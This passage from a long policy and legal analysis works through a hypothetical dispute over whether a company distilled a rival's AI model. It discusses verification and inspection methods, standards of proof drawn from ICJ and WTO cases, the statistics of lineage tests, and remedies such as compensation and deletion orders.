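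These papers are about proving that a model gave a certain answer, not that two models are related. Comparing weights takes simpler arithmetic than running a model, so a proof of descent may be feasible, but nobody appears to have built one for a frontier model. Such a proof would suit State A very well because N is public, so Alpha has both files and could prove that M matches N without showing M to anyone. If N were closed-weight, neither company could produce the proof alone.

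The remaining option is a neutral computing site. Under Article XIII of MIRI's earlier draft, the treaty organisation's staff test models at its own facilities or at monitored data centres, and no party can access a model it did not train unless the owner agrees. Computing infrastructure that both sides trust is "a tall order", according to Scher and Thiergart.

A proposal by Naci Cankaya, which *If you can't trust then verify* calls the Glass Perimeter, is meant to avoid shared chips. Each side brings its own computer into a sealed room, and the computers exchange data only as light. Both computers repeat the calculation. Only a signed verdict leaves the room, and the owner of the data checks it first. The proposal is at an early stage. The inspectors' computer would have held the weights, so it could probably never leave the room intact.

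| Method | What it can show | Could inspectors use it on a frontier model today? |
|---|---|---|
| Hashing | Nobody has changed the file since the company committed to it | Yes |
| Repeating outputs | The committed file is the model in service | Probably, if the developer supplies its settings |
| Secure hardware | A known file went through the agreed test | It runs, but may not withstand a state attacker |
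| Zero-knowledge proof | The result is right, with the file still hidden | Not for lineage tests |
| Neutral site | Both models went through the same test in one place | Only as a temporary, guarded room |

Engineers are trying to close these gaps. Amodo reports in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI* that it is building a pilot to repeat a model's calculations on one rack of Nvidia H200 chips. The start-up Lucid Computing runs a test site where a government-funded team attacks the mechanisms and publishes the results, including failures. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concluded that states could verify rules on data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Chinese, American and other researchers, noted in November that the mechanisms still vary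 in maturity.

An inspection next month would have to rely on guards, cameras and ordinary servers, but Scher and Thiergart point out that physical access can often replace technology that isn't ready. Inspectors can compare weights one layer at a time on a single server. Running N takes more hardware; if N were as large as Kimi K3, its weights alone would fill the memory of about 40 H200 chips.

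### What Alpha has to show

If State A demands a test of N against M, it must make M's weights available for comparison. State A controls M to keep those weights from State B, so it should refuse to send them there. State B, in turn, has no reason to accept a test on Alpha's premises. The test could be held at a neutral site, but because N is already public, only M would have to be moved, and Alpha would take nearly all the risk.

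State B should also check whether the file Alpha provides is M. N is open-weight, so a dishonest Alpha could download N, train it a little further and present the result as M, which would then closely match N. Alpha can rule this out if it deposited a hash of M with the technical body before Beta released N, and if the file with that hash reproduces answers M gave to customers at the time. A developer that wants this protection therefore has to register its models before a suspected derivative is released.

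Investigating a charge of distillation exposes less, because inspectors need Alpha's logs but not M's weights to search Beta's training data for M's answers. They still shouldn't give Beta the logs. If State A is wrong, sharing them would give a competitor 12 million answers it didn't already have.

### How an inspection could fail

Beta might commit to the hash of a clean substitute and keep the real model in service. It could not do this with N, because the hash has to match the file it published. With a closed-weight model, the substitute's outputs would differ from the ones customers get, unless Beta recognised the inspectors' accounts and sent their questions to the substitute. Inspectors should therefore use answers that customers saved before the inspection began, or accounts that Beta cannot identify. The treaty should expressly allow such accounts, because State A's complaint is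 about false accounts.

An undeclared copy is much harder to find, because inspectors who search one building learn nothing about the next. Running a large model takes many chips, and MIRI's later draft, by Scher and colleagues, would require monitoring of any cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips. But storing a model takes only a few drives. Network logs might show a transfer of several terabytes, or an employee might mention the copy. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) says that whistleblower programmes and interviews need relatively little preparation, but that their value depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are.

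Training records could be missing for innocent reasons, since companies do lose or discard data. Beta might also hand over a dataset from which someone had removed M's answers. The inspectors could test for this by training one of N's checkpoints on the data Beta declared and checking whether the result matches the next checkpoint. If Beta had removed data it used, the result should differ.

By the earlier estimate, training a model of M's size on all 12 million answers takes about 3 × 10^22 operations. A thousand modern chips, each doing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, would take about 21 hours, so the inspectors could repeat a twentieth of the work in about an hour. According to Baker and colleagues, detecting data designed to fool such partial reruns is an unsolved problem.

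Leaks to the inspectors may never be detected. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of nuclear and chemical inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, against $500,000 to $3 million for senior engineers at AI companies. An inspector who had read Beta's training methods would be a valuable recruit for Alpha. The Chemical Weapons Convention bars nationals of both disputing states from the team, and MIRI's earlier draft requires both states to approve the inspectors. The approval requirement works only if the states have agreed on a list in advance. Otherwise State B could reject names until Beta had finished deleting.

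It is safer to have software read the data and to let both sides record every message that leaves the room. Even the agreed result could carry secrets, because a p-value printed to 15 digits can hide about 50 bits of information. The software should therefore report only which of a few agreed ranges the p-value falls in.

Refusal of access is the easiest failure to detect. State B might cite its constitution's limits on searches, which the chemical weapons rules allow it to take into account, but it would still have to offer another way to answer the accusation. The inspectors would record what State B refused, and a tribunal might draw conclusions from the refusal under the rules on proof.

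### Beta's inspection, hour by hour

Suppose the invented treaty adopts the Chemical Weapons Convention's voting rule and 84-hour limit on site, along with MIRI's 24-hour deadline for access. The technical body has one team for Beta's site and a second at a neutral site in another country.

| Hour | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | State A requests the inspection, names Beta's sites and submits Alpha's test results. |
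| 1 | The technical body informs State B and the council. State B orders Beta and its cloud provider to stop deleting files, and the provider makes a read-only copy of Beta's storage. |
| 12 | The council's time to stop the inspection runs out. |
| 13 | The inspectors arrive in State B and start watching the site's exits and network traffic. |
| 25 | State B opens the site. Beta has three hours to brief the inspectors and point out unrelated projects. |
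| 28 | The inspectors list the storage. Beta hands over its hashes. |
| 36 | The inspectors check that N's published file is the model behind Beta's paid service. |
| 42 | They start searching the training data for M's answers. At the neutral site, the second team compares M's weights with N's. |
| 72 | The inspectors repeat part of N's final stage of training. |
| 96 | Both states check the messages that will leave the two sites. |
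| 109 | The inspectors leave Beta's site, 84 hours after entering it. |
| 181 | The technical body receives a preliminary report. |

State B would see a draft of the final report within 20 days of the inspection and could ask the technical body to leave out unrelated secrets.

The inspection is weakest on the first day, because Beta has up to 12 hours between the notice and the inspectors' arrival in which it could delete evidence. If Beta owns its servers, no cloud provider will make an independent copy, and the inspectors would have to look for gaps in backups and system logs. A standing duty to keep the training records of large models would help more than a shorter deadline, because Beta would have to explain any gap whenever it arose.

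For the search at hour 42, the inspectors bring two sets of 100,000 answers. One comes from Alpha's logs. The other contains answers that M has just given to the same questions and that Beta has never received. Before travelling, the inspectors cut both sets into runs of 50 words and turn each run into a hash with a secret key, so nobody at Beta can read the text. Their computer does the same to Beta's training data and counts the matches.

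Quotations and stock phrases should appear about equally often in both sets. If 60,000 of the logged answers matched and 20 of the fresh ones did, the only realistic explanation would be that Beta's data included the logged answers.

The search would miss answers that Beta had reworded or translated, as the Shanghai researchers translated o1's. To catch those, the inspectors would need their own language model to read Beta's data for meaning, which State B would find harder to accept. Even many matches would not show whether Beta ran the false accounts or bought the answers from a dealer. Purchase records and file dates might show this, if the inspection request covered them.

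## Burden and standard of proof

A tribunal would have to decide the case even if inspectors left Beta's site with some questions unanswered. The burden of proof determines which side loses if a fact remains uncertain, and the standard of proof determines how sure the judges must be to accept a fact.

### Who has to prove what

The International Court of Justice (ICJ) puts the burden of proving a fact on the party that asserts it, a rule it called well established in the Srebrenica case (ICJ 2007). State A would have to prove that N descends from M and that State B directed the work or failed to prevent it. If State B replies that Beta bought the answers from a dealer, it should produce some evidence of the purchase, but State A still loses if the judges cannot tell which account is true.

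A respondent carries the burden of proving its own defences. In October 1987, during the war between Iran and Iraq, a missile hit the *Sea Isle City*, a Kuwaiti tanker sailing under the American flag. The United States blamed Iran and attacked Iranian oil platforms three days later. Iran sued, and the United States pleaded self-defence. According to the ICJ's *Summary of the Judgment of 6 November 2003* (2003), the United States therefore had to show that Iran was responsible for the missile strike. Iran suggested that Iraq had fired the missile. The Court held that the United States had not proved Iran's responsibility, and the Court did not need to decide who had fired.

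The United States had stronger evidence about a second incident, but it was also insufficient. After the warship *Samuel B. Roberts* struck a mine in April 1988, searchers found moored mines with Iranian serial numbers in the same area. The Court considered this highly suggestive but not conclusive, because Iraq had been laying mines too. A positive test for distillation could face a similar objection, since it connects N to M's answers without showing who collected them.

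WTO law allocates the burden of proof more explicitly. In *US – Wool Shirts* (1997), India challenged a US limit on imports of Indian wool shirts and blouses. The Appellate Body held that whoever asserts a claim or defence must first make a prima facie case, meaning enough evidence to raise a presumption that the assertion is true. The other side then loses unless it rebuts the presumption. If State A made such a case about State B's courts, State B would lose on that point if it stayed silent. If State A relied on an exception to defend a ban on N, State A would first have to make a prima facie case that the exception applied.

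### How sure the judges must be

International judges rarely quantify their certainty, and *Taking and Assessing Evidence in International Adjudication* (2017) notes that they do not feel obliged to say which standard they used. *Consistency in the ICJ's Approach to the Standard of Proof* (2022) treats the Court's many phrases for the standard of proof as variations on three standards: prima facie evidence, a preponderance of evidence and proof beyond reasonable doubt. The table adds the weaker American test for comparison.

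| Standard | What the decision-maker needs | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable cause | Specific facts that support a suspicion | The American Entity List |
| Prima facie case | Enough evidence to call for an answer | The first stage of a WTO claim |
| Balance of probabilities (preponderance) | The fact is more likely than not | Less serious claims, in the view of some ICJ judges |
| Fully conclusive evidence | The judges are fully convinced | Charges of exceptional gravity at the ICJ |

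In the Srebrenica case, Bosnia argued for the balance of probabilities because it was alleging a breach of treaty, not a crime, while Serbia argued for proof that left no room for reasonable doubt. The Court required fully conclusive evidence that genocide had happened and that it was attributable to Serbia. For the claim that Serbia had failed to prevent genocide, it required a high level of certainty that matched the seriousness of the charge. *Revisiting the Standard of Proof for Charges of Exceptional Gravity* (2023) criticises the Court for allowing so little flexibility when evidence of the killers' intent is hard to get.

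Even eyewitness testimony may not meet the highest standard. In the ICJ's *Corfu Channel Case* (1949), Britain first argued that Yugoslav ships had laid the mines in collusion with Albania. Karel Kovacic, a former Yugoslav naval officer, testified that he had seen mines loaded onto two minesweepers, which left port about four days before the explosions and returned a few days after. The Court held that this did not prove where the ships had laid the mines, and that such a serious charge required more certainty. Similarly, testimony from a former Beta engineer who saw only that colleagues were collecting M's answers would not prove what they did with them.

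A claim over a derivative should not need fully conclusive evidence, because it concerns commercial harm rather than loss of life. In his separate opinion in *Pulp Mills* (ICJ, 2010), Judge Christopher Greenwood argued that Argentina had to prove its facts only on the balance of probabilities, because a higher standard would make environmental claims almost impossible to prove. The same reasoning applies to a claim that State B did not supervise Beta.

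State A could lose this advantage by exaggerating. In her separate opinion in the ICJ's Oil Platforms case (2003), Judge Rosalyn Higgins saw general agreement that graver charges need stronger evidence. If State A accuses State B's government of organising a vast theft, the judges may demand more proof than they would for a claim of poor supervision. Higgins also criticised the Court for not saying which standard of proof it had applied to the United States. State A might likewise not find out how much evidence it needed until it reads the judgment.

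### Facts that only the respondent can see

*Corfu Channel* helps State A somewhat when evidence is in State B. The Court held that a state's control over its territory neither proves that it knew of a wrong there nor shifts the burden of proof. But because the victim often cannot get direct proof from territory that another state controls, it may rely more freely on circumstantial evidence, provided the inferences leave no room for reasonable doubt. The state where the wrong happened may also have to explain itself, and cannot simply plead ignorance.

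The Court used two sets of facts to find that Albania had known about the mines. The first was Albania's behaviour. It watched the channel so closely that it had fired towards British cruisers that May, yet it neither protested about a minefield in its own waters nor held an inquiry. The second was how easily lookouts on the coast could have seen the minelaying. On a moonless night in January 1949, the Court's naval experts had a blacked-out motor vessel sail past a lookout post at St George's Monastery. Observers there heard it from 1,800 metres away and could see it up to about 1,900 metres away. The minelayers must have passed within about 500 metres of the coast.

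Five of the 16 judges voted against holding Albania responsible. Judge Zoričić pointed out that nobody knew the date of the minelaying or the weather that night. *Dissenting opinion by Judge Krylov* doubts that a court can hold a state responsible on indirect evidence at all.

State A could make a similar argument about State B's knowledge. If State B closely monitors its internet traffic, received a detailed warning and made no inquiries, a tribunal might infer that it knew what Beta was doing. The warning would be the most important evidence. Monitoring alone would prove little, because encrypted queries sent through a foreign reseller are much harder to notice than a ship 500 metres from a lookout post.

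### Documents that a party withholds

A tribunal can draw an adverse inference from missing evidence by assuming that the evidence would have hurt the party withholding it. The ICJ has been reluctant to do this. In *Corfu Channel*, Albania said that the British warships had come to intimidate it and observe its coastal defences. The Court asked Britain for the ships' orders, known as XCU, and Britain refused, citing naval secrecy. The Court accepted that it could not know what the orders said, but drew no conclusion against Britain from the refusal and found the passage lawful.

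In the Srebrenica case, Serbia blacked out passages of documents from its Supreme Defence Council as military secrets and refused to produce full copies. Bosnia asked the Court to order the full text and argued that Serbia should bear the burden of proof on attribution. The Court declined to do either, pointing out that Bosnia had plenty of other evidence, especially the public records of the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. It merely noted Bosnia's suggestion that the Court could draw its own conclusions. Judge Awn Al-Khasawneh dissented, arguing that the documents would probably have clarified the central questions. State A would have a stronger argument than Bosnia, because no public archive holds Beta's training data.

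The WTO has gone further in principle. In *Canada – Aircraft* (1999), Brazil accused Canada of subsidising exports of regional jets. The panel asked Canada how one airline's purchase had been financed, and Canada refused to say, even though the panel had adopted rules to protect business secrets. The Appellate Body held that Canada had a duty to answer and that panels may draw adverse inferences from a refusal. However, the panel had declined to draw one, and the Appellate Body upheld that decision, though it said it might well have decided otherwise.

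A tribunal could fairly draw an inference against State B if State A had first produced a positive test or similar evidence, State B could legally order Beta to produce the data, and the tribunal had offered to protect Beta's secrets. The inference would be harder to justify if State B withheld the data under the WTO's security exception, because the tribunal would then be penalising State B for using a treaty right.

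### Intelligence that the accuser will not show

State A may also have evidence that it wants to keep secret. During the *Nicaragua* case, the United States said that it would not risk its security by showing sensitive intelligence to a court with two judges from Warsaw Pact countries. The United States stopped taking part, and the Court found too little evidence that Nicaragua's government was responsible for sending arms to rebels in El Salvador. The ICJ can hold hearings in private, but it has no regular procedure for evidence that the other side has not seen, so State A would have to share its intercepts with State B or leave them out of its case.

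A public summary such as the American agencies' September advisory would carry little weight. The Court is cautious about material that a party prepared for the case or that comes from a single source. It prefers records made at the time by people with direct knowledge, and pays particular attention to statements that damage the speaker's own side. In the Srebrenica case, it gave no weight to the charges in prosecutors' indictments but treated the UN tribunal's findings after a full trial as highly persuasive, because the defence had been able to cross-examine the witnesses. A domestic judgment against Beta would therefore help State A, provided Beta had defended itself in the case.

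State A also could not take the evidence by force without legal risk. Three weeks after the explosions in the Corfu Channel, Britain swept the minefield against Albania's wishes, arguing that it had to secure the mines before someone removed them. The Court unanimously held that this violated Albania's sovereignty, but it also relied on the mines to establish what had hit the ships. A tribunal might likewise accept a training file that State A's agents had taken from Beta's servers and still hold State A responsible for taking it.

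### What a positive test is worth

Suppose a test flags 80 percent of true derivatives and 0.1 percent of unrelated models, which is close to the best watermark result that Chang and colleagues reported. The probability that a flagged model is a derivative depends on the prior, which is the probability of descent estimated before the test.

Take 100,000 models, of which 10 percent are derivatives of M. The test flags 8,000 of the 10,000 derivatives and 90 of the 90,000 unrelated models, so about 99 percent of the flagged models are derivatives. If only one model in 1,000 is a derivative, the test flags 80 of the 100 derivatives and about 100 of the 99,900 unrelated models. A flagged model is then a derivative only about 44 percent of the time. In general:

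probability of descent after a flag = (prior × 0.8) / (prior × 0.8 + (1 − prior) × false positive rate)

| Probability of descent before the test | After a flag, with 0.1% false positives | After a flag, with 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.9% | 94% |
| 10% | 99% | 64% |
| 1% | 89% | 14% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 44% | 1.6% |

A probability of 64 percent meets the balance-of-probabilities standard, but 44 percent does not, and neither comes close to fully conclusive evidence. The 5 percent column shows why the usual scientific threshold should not be treated as proof. Rawat and colleagues use that threshold but require significant results on two separate sets of questions, and both results must identify the same teacher. This makes a false alarm less likely, though an oddity in the suspect model could produce misleading results on both sets.

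The right prior depends on why anyone tested N. If Alpha already had good reason to suspect Beta, 10 percent may be too low. If a treaty organisation tests every new model, one in 1,000 may be realistic. Screening 500 unrelated models per round at a false positive rate of 0.1 percent produces one false flag every two rounds on average. A flag from routine screening should therefore lead to a second test of a different kind before anyone makes an accusation. If the second test had the same error rates and its errors were independent of the first's, two flags would raise the probability from one in 1,000 to 99.8 percent.

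A negative result is weaker evidence, because this test misses one derivative in five. It lowers a prior probability of 10 percent to about 2 percent. Chang and colleagues also limit a negative result to the subject tested, so a negative result on mathematics questions would not show that Beta had trained N's programming skills without M.

The prior probability of derivation hardly matters when a comparison of weights gives a p-value like the 10^-308 that Zhu and colleagues obtained. At that point, it is far more likely that someone compared the wrong files than that the match is a coincidence, so State B would do better to question how Alpha handled the files than to dispute the statistics.

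### Adding the account logs

State A would want to multiply the strength of the test by the strength of the logs. That works only if the two are independent, meaning that an innocent explanation for one would not also explain the other. In this case, one innocent explanation might account for both. If a data dealer ran the 20,000 accounts and sold the answers, the logs would show a huge collection campaign and the test would flag N, even though Beta never opened an account.

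The table uses invented priors for three explanations. The test has an 80 percent chance of flagging N under either of the first two and a 0.1 percent chance under the third. The last column adds a payment record linking the accounts to Beta, and assumes that such a record is ten times as likely under the first explanation as under either of the others.

| Explanation | Before the test | After a flag | After a flag and a payment link |
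|---|---|---|---|
| Beta ran the accounts | 10% | 66% | 95% |
| Beta got M's answers from someone else | 5% | 33% | 5% |
| N did not learn from M | 85% | 1% | 0.1% |

The flag makes it 99 percent likely that N learned from M, but only 66 percent likely that Beta ran the accounts. The payment record changes this, but logs that merely show a large collection campaign do not, because they fit the first two explanations equally well. Whether Beta ran the accounts could decide the case if the treaty covers only developers who knew, or had good reason to know, that someone had taken the answers without permission.

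State A could also count the logs twice. If Alpha tested N because the logs pointed to Beta, the prior of 10 percent already includes them. If Alpha instead searched the logs only after the test had flagged N, it might by chance find an account that seemed connected to Beta, as it might for any large company. The Court similarly warned in *Nicaragua* that many reports of the same fact from a single source are worth no more than one. Alpha's test, Alpha's logs and a government advisory based on both may amount to one source.

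### How courts use experts

Few judges could check such a calculation or the test behind it. In *Pulp Mills*, Argentina and Uruguay had scientists address the Court as members of their legal teams, so nobody could cross-examine them as witnesses. The Court disapproved of this practice but assessed the scientific evidence itself and found that Argentina had not proved its pollution claims.

The *Joint Dissenting Opinion of Judges Al-Khasawneh and Simma* (2010) called this method flawed. It argued that judges could not decide alone whether a river needs a two-dimensional or three-dimensional model, and that the Court had made Argentina prove claims the Court could not fully understand. In the dissenters' view, the Court should have appointed its own experts, as it did in *Corfu Channel*, or had the parties' experts cross-examined. They also objected to "experts fantômes" (phantom experts),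 whom the Court consults privately. Robert Jennings, a former president of the Court, had written that it often used cartographers and other specialists without telling the parties.

The dissenters were right about the method, even if better experts might have reached the same result. Secret advice would be especially risky in a dispute over models, because State B could not object if the adviser had once worked for Alpha. The Court has since improved its practice. Experts faced cross-examination in the whaling case between Australia and Japan, decided in 2014, and the Court has appointed its own experts in at least two later cases.

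Al-Khasawneh and Simma praised WTO panels for readily consulting outside experts. They also praised the way the tribunal in an arbitration between Guyana and Suriname used an independent hydrographer. The tribunal told the hydrographer which facts to examine, then let both governments comment on the report before adopting it. A tribunal examining N could follow the same procedure when it puts questions to a technical panel.

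The experts should also check the examiner's method by giving the examiner a mixture of related and unrelated models without saying which is which. This would expose a bad method, but it could hardly confirm a false positive rate of 0.1 percent. By the 3/*n* rule that inspectors use for random checks, the examiner would have to clear about 3,000 unrelated models without a false flag before the experts could be 95 percent sure that the rate was below 0.1 percent, and there are far fewer independently trained frontier models than that. Tests whose error rate can be calculated from shuffled copies or decoy keys avoid this problem, so a tribunal should prefer them where they apply.

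### A duty to keep training records

A treaty could require developers to keep their training data and checkpoints, and presume that a model is a derivative if its developer cannot produce them. Article 34 of TRIPS, which covers patents on manufacturing processes, is a precedent. A patent owner often cannot see how a rival makes an identical product, so courts can order the rival to prove that it used a different process if the owner has made reasonable efforts to find out and the rival probably used the patented one. Courts must also take the rival's business secrets into account. Article 34 does not cover trade secrets, so State A could not use it against N.

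The main argument for the proposal is that only Beta can produce the records, and without a duty to keep them, it may gain by deleting them. Storage is cheap for a large developer. Thirty trillion tokens of text take up about 120 terabytes, which fits on a few large hard drives, though a full set of checkpoints needs more.

Missing records are not strong evidence by themselves. Suppose 60 percent of developers with something to hide lose their records and 10 percent of innocent ones do. A loss would then raise a probability of 64 percent, the result of the weaker test above, to about 91 percent. If 40 percent of innocent developers lost their records, the probability would rise only to 73 percent. A duty to keep records therefore strengthens the inference by making innocent losses rarer. But if nobody has tested the model and the prior is one in 1,000, a loss raises the probability to only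 0.6 percent, even with the lower rate of innocent losses. State A should therefore have to produce a positive test with a known error rate before the burden shifts. Otherwise a company could force its rivals to open their files just by accusing them.

The duty should cover only large models whose training began after the rule took effect, since Beta cannot keep data it has already lawfully deleted. Privacy law or an expired licence may require a developer to delete some data. The developer could keep hashes of 50-word runs of the deleted text, which would still let inspectors search for M's answers. Developers would probably resist keeping everything else, because authors suing them over copyright could demand the same records.

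Beta should also be able to rebut the presumption. If a fire destroyed the training data, surviving checkpoints or a backup at the cloud provider might still show how Beta made N. The presumption would establish only that N is a derivative. It would not make State B responsible, unless State B had promised to make its developers keep records and had failed to do so.

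## Remedies, and checking that weights were deleted

If State A proves its case, State B must repair the harm, even if the treaty it broke does not mention remedies. The rule comes from *Case Concerning The Factory At Chorzów* (1928), decided by the Permanent Court of International Justice, the predecessor of today's International Court of Justice. Poland had seized a German-owned factory in Upper Silesia although a treaty forbade it. The Court held that reparation should, as far as possible, recreate the situation that would probably have existed without the breach. Both sides agreed that Poland could not return the factory, so Poland had to pay its value and cover any further loss.

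For N, that means a world in which Beta never trained on M's answers. Deleting N would come closest to it, but N is already public.

### What State B would owe

The International Law Commission's articles, published in the Centre for International Law's *2001 Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), turn the principle into specific duties. State B would have to:

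- stop the wrongful act if it is still going on and, where circumstances require it, give assurances that it will not happen again;
- restore the earlier situation, unless this is impossible or the burden is out of all proportion to the benefit of restoring it rather than paying;
- pay for any remaining damage that has a financial value, including lost profits if State A can prove them;
- acknowledge the breach, express regret or apologise for whatever money cannot repair, though not in a humiliating form.

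Whether State B still has a breach to stop depends on what the treaty bans. If it bans only making derivatives, the breach ended when Beta finished training N. If it also bans distributing them, the breach continues for as long as Beta offers N for download, and State B must make Beta take N down.

Any money would go to State A. The PCIJ treated a company's loss only as a convenient scale for calculating what one state owes another. Governments usually pass such payments on to the company, but international law does not clearly oblige them to.

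State A might also win its case but receive no compensation. In the Srebrenica case, the International Court of Justice found that Serbia had failed to prevent genocide but awarded Bosnia no compensation, because nobody had shown that the killings would have been averted if Serbia had tried to stop them. If State B's only breach was poor supervision, State A would have to show that proper supervision would probably have stopped Beta. A warning would help a great deal to show this if it was sent while Beta was still collecting answers, but not if it was sent after N's release.

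The articles also reduce reparation if the injured side contributed to the harm. If Alpha noticed the false accounts in the second week but let them run for two months to gather evidence, State B would have a good argument that it should not pay for most of what the accounts collected.

Even a clear award may go unpaid for decades. In 1949 the International Court of Justice ordered Albania to pay Britain £843,947 for the ships and sailors lost in the Corfu Channel, and Albania settled the debt only in the 1990s, for $2 million.

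### Limits on countermeasures

If State B refuses to comply, State A may take countermeasures, which means suspending a duty it owes State B. For example, it could deny State B's airline landing rights that a treaty guarantees. Unfriendly acts that break no duty, such as refusing visas, need no special justification. An Entity List entry may be such an act, unless it breaks a trade agreement.

The 2001 articles allow countermeasures only to make the wrongdoer comply, not to punish it. State A must first demand compliance, announce its decision to take countermeasures and offer to negotiate, although it can act at once if it needs to preserve its rights. It may not use force, violate basic human rights or target State B's diplomats. As far as possible, it must choose reversible measures, and it must end them once State B complies. It must suspend them if the wrongful act has stopped, a tribunal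 with binding powers has the case, and State B is cooperating with the tribunal.

Countermeasures must also be proportionate. France had stopped Pan Am from changing to a smaller aircraft in London on its way to Paris, and the United States planned to bar Air France from flying to Los Angeles in response. In 1978, arbitrators accepted the American plan. Both measures concerned air services, and the arbitrators did not think the American one clearly disproportionate. In 1997, the International Court rejected Czechoslovakia's diversion of most of the Danube's water after Hungary had abandoned a joint dam project. State A would be safest suspending something related to AI, such as a research agreement.

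A cyber attack to erase N from Beta's servers would be much harder to defend. The erasure might be permanent, and if the servers are in State C, the attack would also violate duties that State A owes to State C. The attack would achieve little if other people have copies.

The greatest danger for State A is being wrong about the facts, because a state takes countermeasures at its own risk. If State A suspends landing rights because a lineage test flagged N as a derivative of M, and N turns out to be unrelated to M, State A has broken the law and owes State B reparation.

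### Retaliation through the WTO

WTO members may not suspend their WTO duties on their own judgement. In a similar case, Mexico taxed soft drinks made with sweeteners other than cane sugar and argued that the tax was meant to make the United States comply with a different trade agreement. A WTO panel rejected this argument in 2005 because the exception Mexico relied on covers only the enforcement of a country's own laws. The Appellate Body agreed the next year.

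A member that wins a WTO case can ask for permission to retaliate if the loser has not complied by the deadline. The retaliation must match the trade the winner is losing, and arbitrators settle any disagreement over the amount. WTO remedies generally don't cover past harm, so a successful TRIPS complaint would not compensate Alpha for the answers Beta has already taken.

The winner should normally retaliate in the same sector. If that would not be practicable or effective, it may turn to another sector under the same agreement, and then, if the circumstances are serious enough, to another agreement. Trade lawyers call this cross-retaliation, and two disputes show how useful it is.

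In *US – Gambling*, Antigua imported so little from the United States that retaliatory tariffs would have hurt only Antiguans, so it asked to suspend protection of US intellectual property worth $3.4 billion a year. In 2007 arbitrators accepted the method but allowed only $21 million a year, because they thought the United States could have complied by opening remote betting on horse races alone. WTO members authorised the retaliation in 2013, but Antigua does not appear to have used it.

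Brazil did better in *US – Cotton*, which concerned American farm subsidies. In 2009 arbitrators allowed it to retaliate by up to $147.3 million a year for one group of subsidies, plus an amount for export credit guarantees that varied each year and was $147.4 million on 2006 figures. Brazil could retaliate against services and intellectual property only if the total passed a threshold. In 2010 it calculated a total of $829 million, including $238 million that it could apply to those areas, and began preparing to suspend American patents and copyrights. The United States then agreed to pay $147.3 million a year into a fund for Brazilian cotton growers, and Brazil never retaliated. The United States ended the dispute in 2014 by paying a further $300 million.

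Cross-retaliation could also work against State A. If State B won its challenge to a ban on N and State A kept the ban, State B could ask to suspend trade-secret protection for State A's companies. With permission, it could let its own companies use Alpha's secrets, up to a yearly limit, without breaching TRIPS. State B would first have to show that ordinary tariffs would not work, which is difficult for a country that imports a lot from State A. Neither side can retaliate if the loser has appealed to the empty Appellate Body, because retaliation requires an adopted ruling.

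### Putting a price on 12 million answers

Suppose Alpha charges $25 per million output tokens. At the 2,000 tokens per answer assumed earlier, Beta collected 24 billion tokens, which cost $600,000. If M cost $1 billion to develop, that is less than a thousandth of the development cost. The table adds other possible measures, and all its figures are invented.

| Measure | Amount | Main difficulty |
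|---|---|---|
| Price of the answers | $0.6 million | The false accounts may already have paid it |
| Alpha's lost profit | $20 million | N is only one of Alpha's competitors |
| Research cost that Beta saved | $80 million | Nobody knows what N would have cost without M |
| Beta's profit from N | $10 million | It measures Beta's gain and not Alpha's loss |
| Cost of developing M | $1 billion | Alpha still has M |

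The price of the answers is the easiest measure of compensation to prove, but it is the worst one, because Alpha sold answers for customers to read and never sold anyone the right to train a competitor with them. In the Chorzów factory case, the PCIJ held that Poland could not pay merely what a lawful expropriation would have cost, because it thought this would make lawful and unlawful takings financially indistinguishable. Similarly, if Beta owed only $600,000, it would pay no more for answers obtained through 20,000 false accounts than an honest customer would.

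The cost of developing M is far higher than Alpha's loss, since Alpha can still sell M. Just Security notes that American laboratories invest billions in training compute and try to recoup it through subscriptions and paid access. Alpha has lost only some of that income.

Lost profit is therefore the most conventional measure. Suppose Alpha's sales in the year after N's release are $200 million below its forecast, half of that shortfall comes from customers who moved to N, and half of every dollar of sales is profit. Alpha's lost profit from N is then $50 million. But Beta would have released some model even without distillation. If that weaker model would still have attracted 60 percent of those customers, distillation caused only $20 million of the loss. Tribunals are wary of such calculations and have mostly awarded lost future profits where a contract or a long record of earnings made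 the income reasonably certain. A company whose best product is a few months old has neither.

Nobody can easily say how much M's answers improved N. Just Security accepts that the gain from a distillation campaign is hard to measure from outside and probably varies with the skill in question and the distiller's own engineering.

American courts have disagreed about awarding compensation based on saved research costs. Employees of Tata Consultancy Services posed as a customer's staff to download confidential documents from the health-software company Epic Systems. In 2020 a federal appeals court in Chicago upheld $140 million in compensation based on the development costs Tata avoided. In 2023 another appeals court, in New York, struck out a similar $285 million award against the software company Syntel, because the owner's secrets had kept their value and an injunction already stopped Syntel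 from using them. That reasoning helps Beta less, since no injunction can stop strangers from using N.

An international tribunal would probably not award saved costs or Beta's profits directly, because the 2001 articles base compensation on the injured state's damage, not the wrongdoer's gain. But it could use them to estimate a licence fee. Alpha would have wanted at least the $20 million it stood to lose, and Beta would have paid at most the $80 million it stood to save. A tribunal might settle on the midpoint, $50 million. Such a fee seems fairer than any of the five measures in the table. However, this method does not work if Alpha expected to lose more than Beta could save, because no fee would then have suited both.

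A tribunal can also award a lump sum when the damage is certain but its size is not. In 2022 the International Court of Justice awarded the Democratic Republic of the Congo $325 million for Uganda's occupation of part of its territory. The Congo had asked for more than $11 billion. Alpha could add reasonable expenses for blocking the accounts and limiting the harm. State A probably could not recover the cost of the time its officials spent on the case. The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea refused such a claim in 1999 because the officials had been doing their normal work.

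### Orders to delete a model

Monetary compensation would leave N in place. No court or regulator appears to have ordered a company to delete a model over distillation, and the closest precedents concern privacy.

According to Digiday's *Why the FTC is forcing tech firms to kill their algorithms*, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer-protection agency, first demanded that a company delete its algorithms in 2019. The company was Cambridge Analytica, a political data firm that had gathered information through a Facebook app. Everalbum, which ran a photo-storage app, followed in 2021. The FTC (2022) then reached a settlement with the weight-loss company WW and its children's app, Kurbo. In 2023 it proposed an order against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, which had used facial recognition in its shops. The order would also have required Rite Aid to tell third parties to delete what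 they had made. South Korea's data protection regulator used this remedy in a cross-border case, its decision on the payment company Alipay (PIPC, 2025).

| Company | Wrongly obtained data | What the company had to delete |
|---|---|---|
| Cambridge Analytica, 2019 | Facebook users' data | The data and any algorithm that came from it, even partly |
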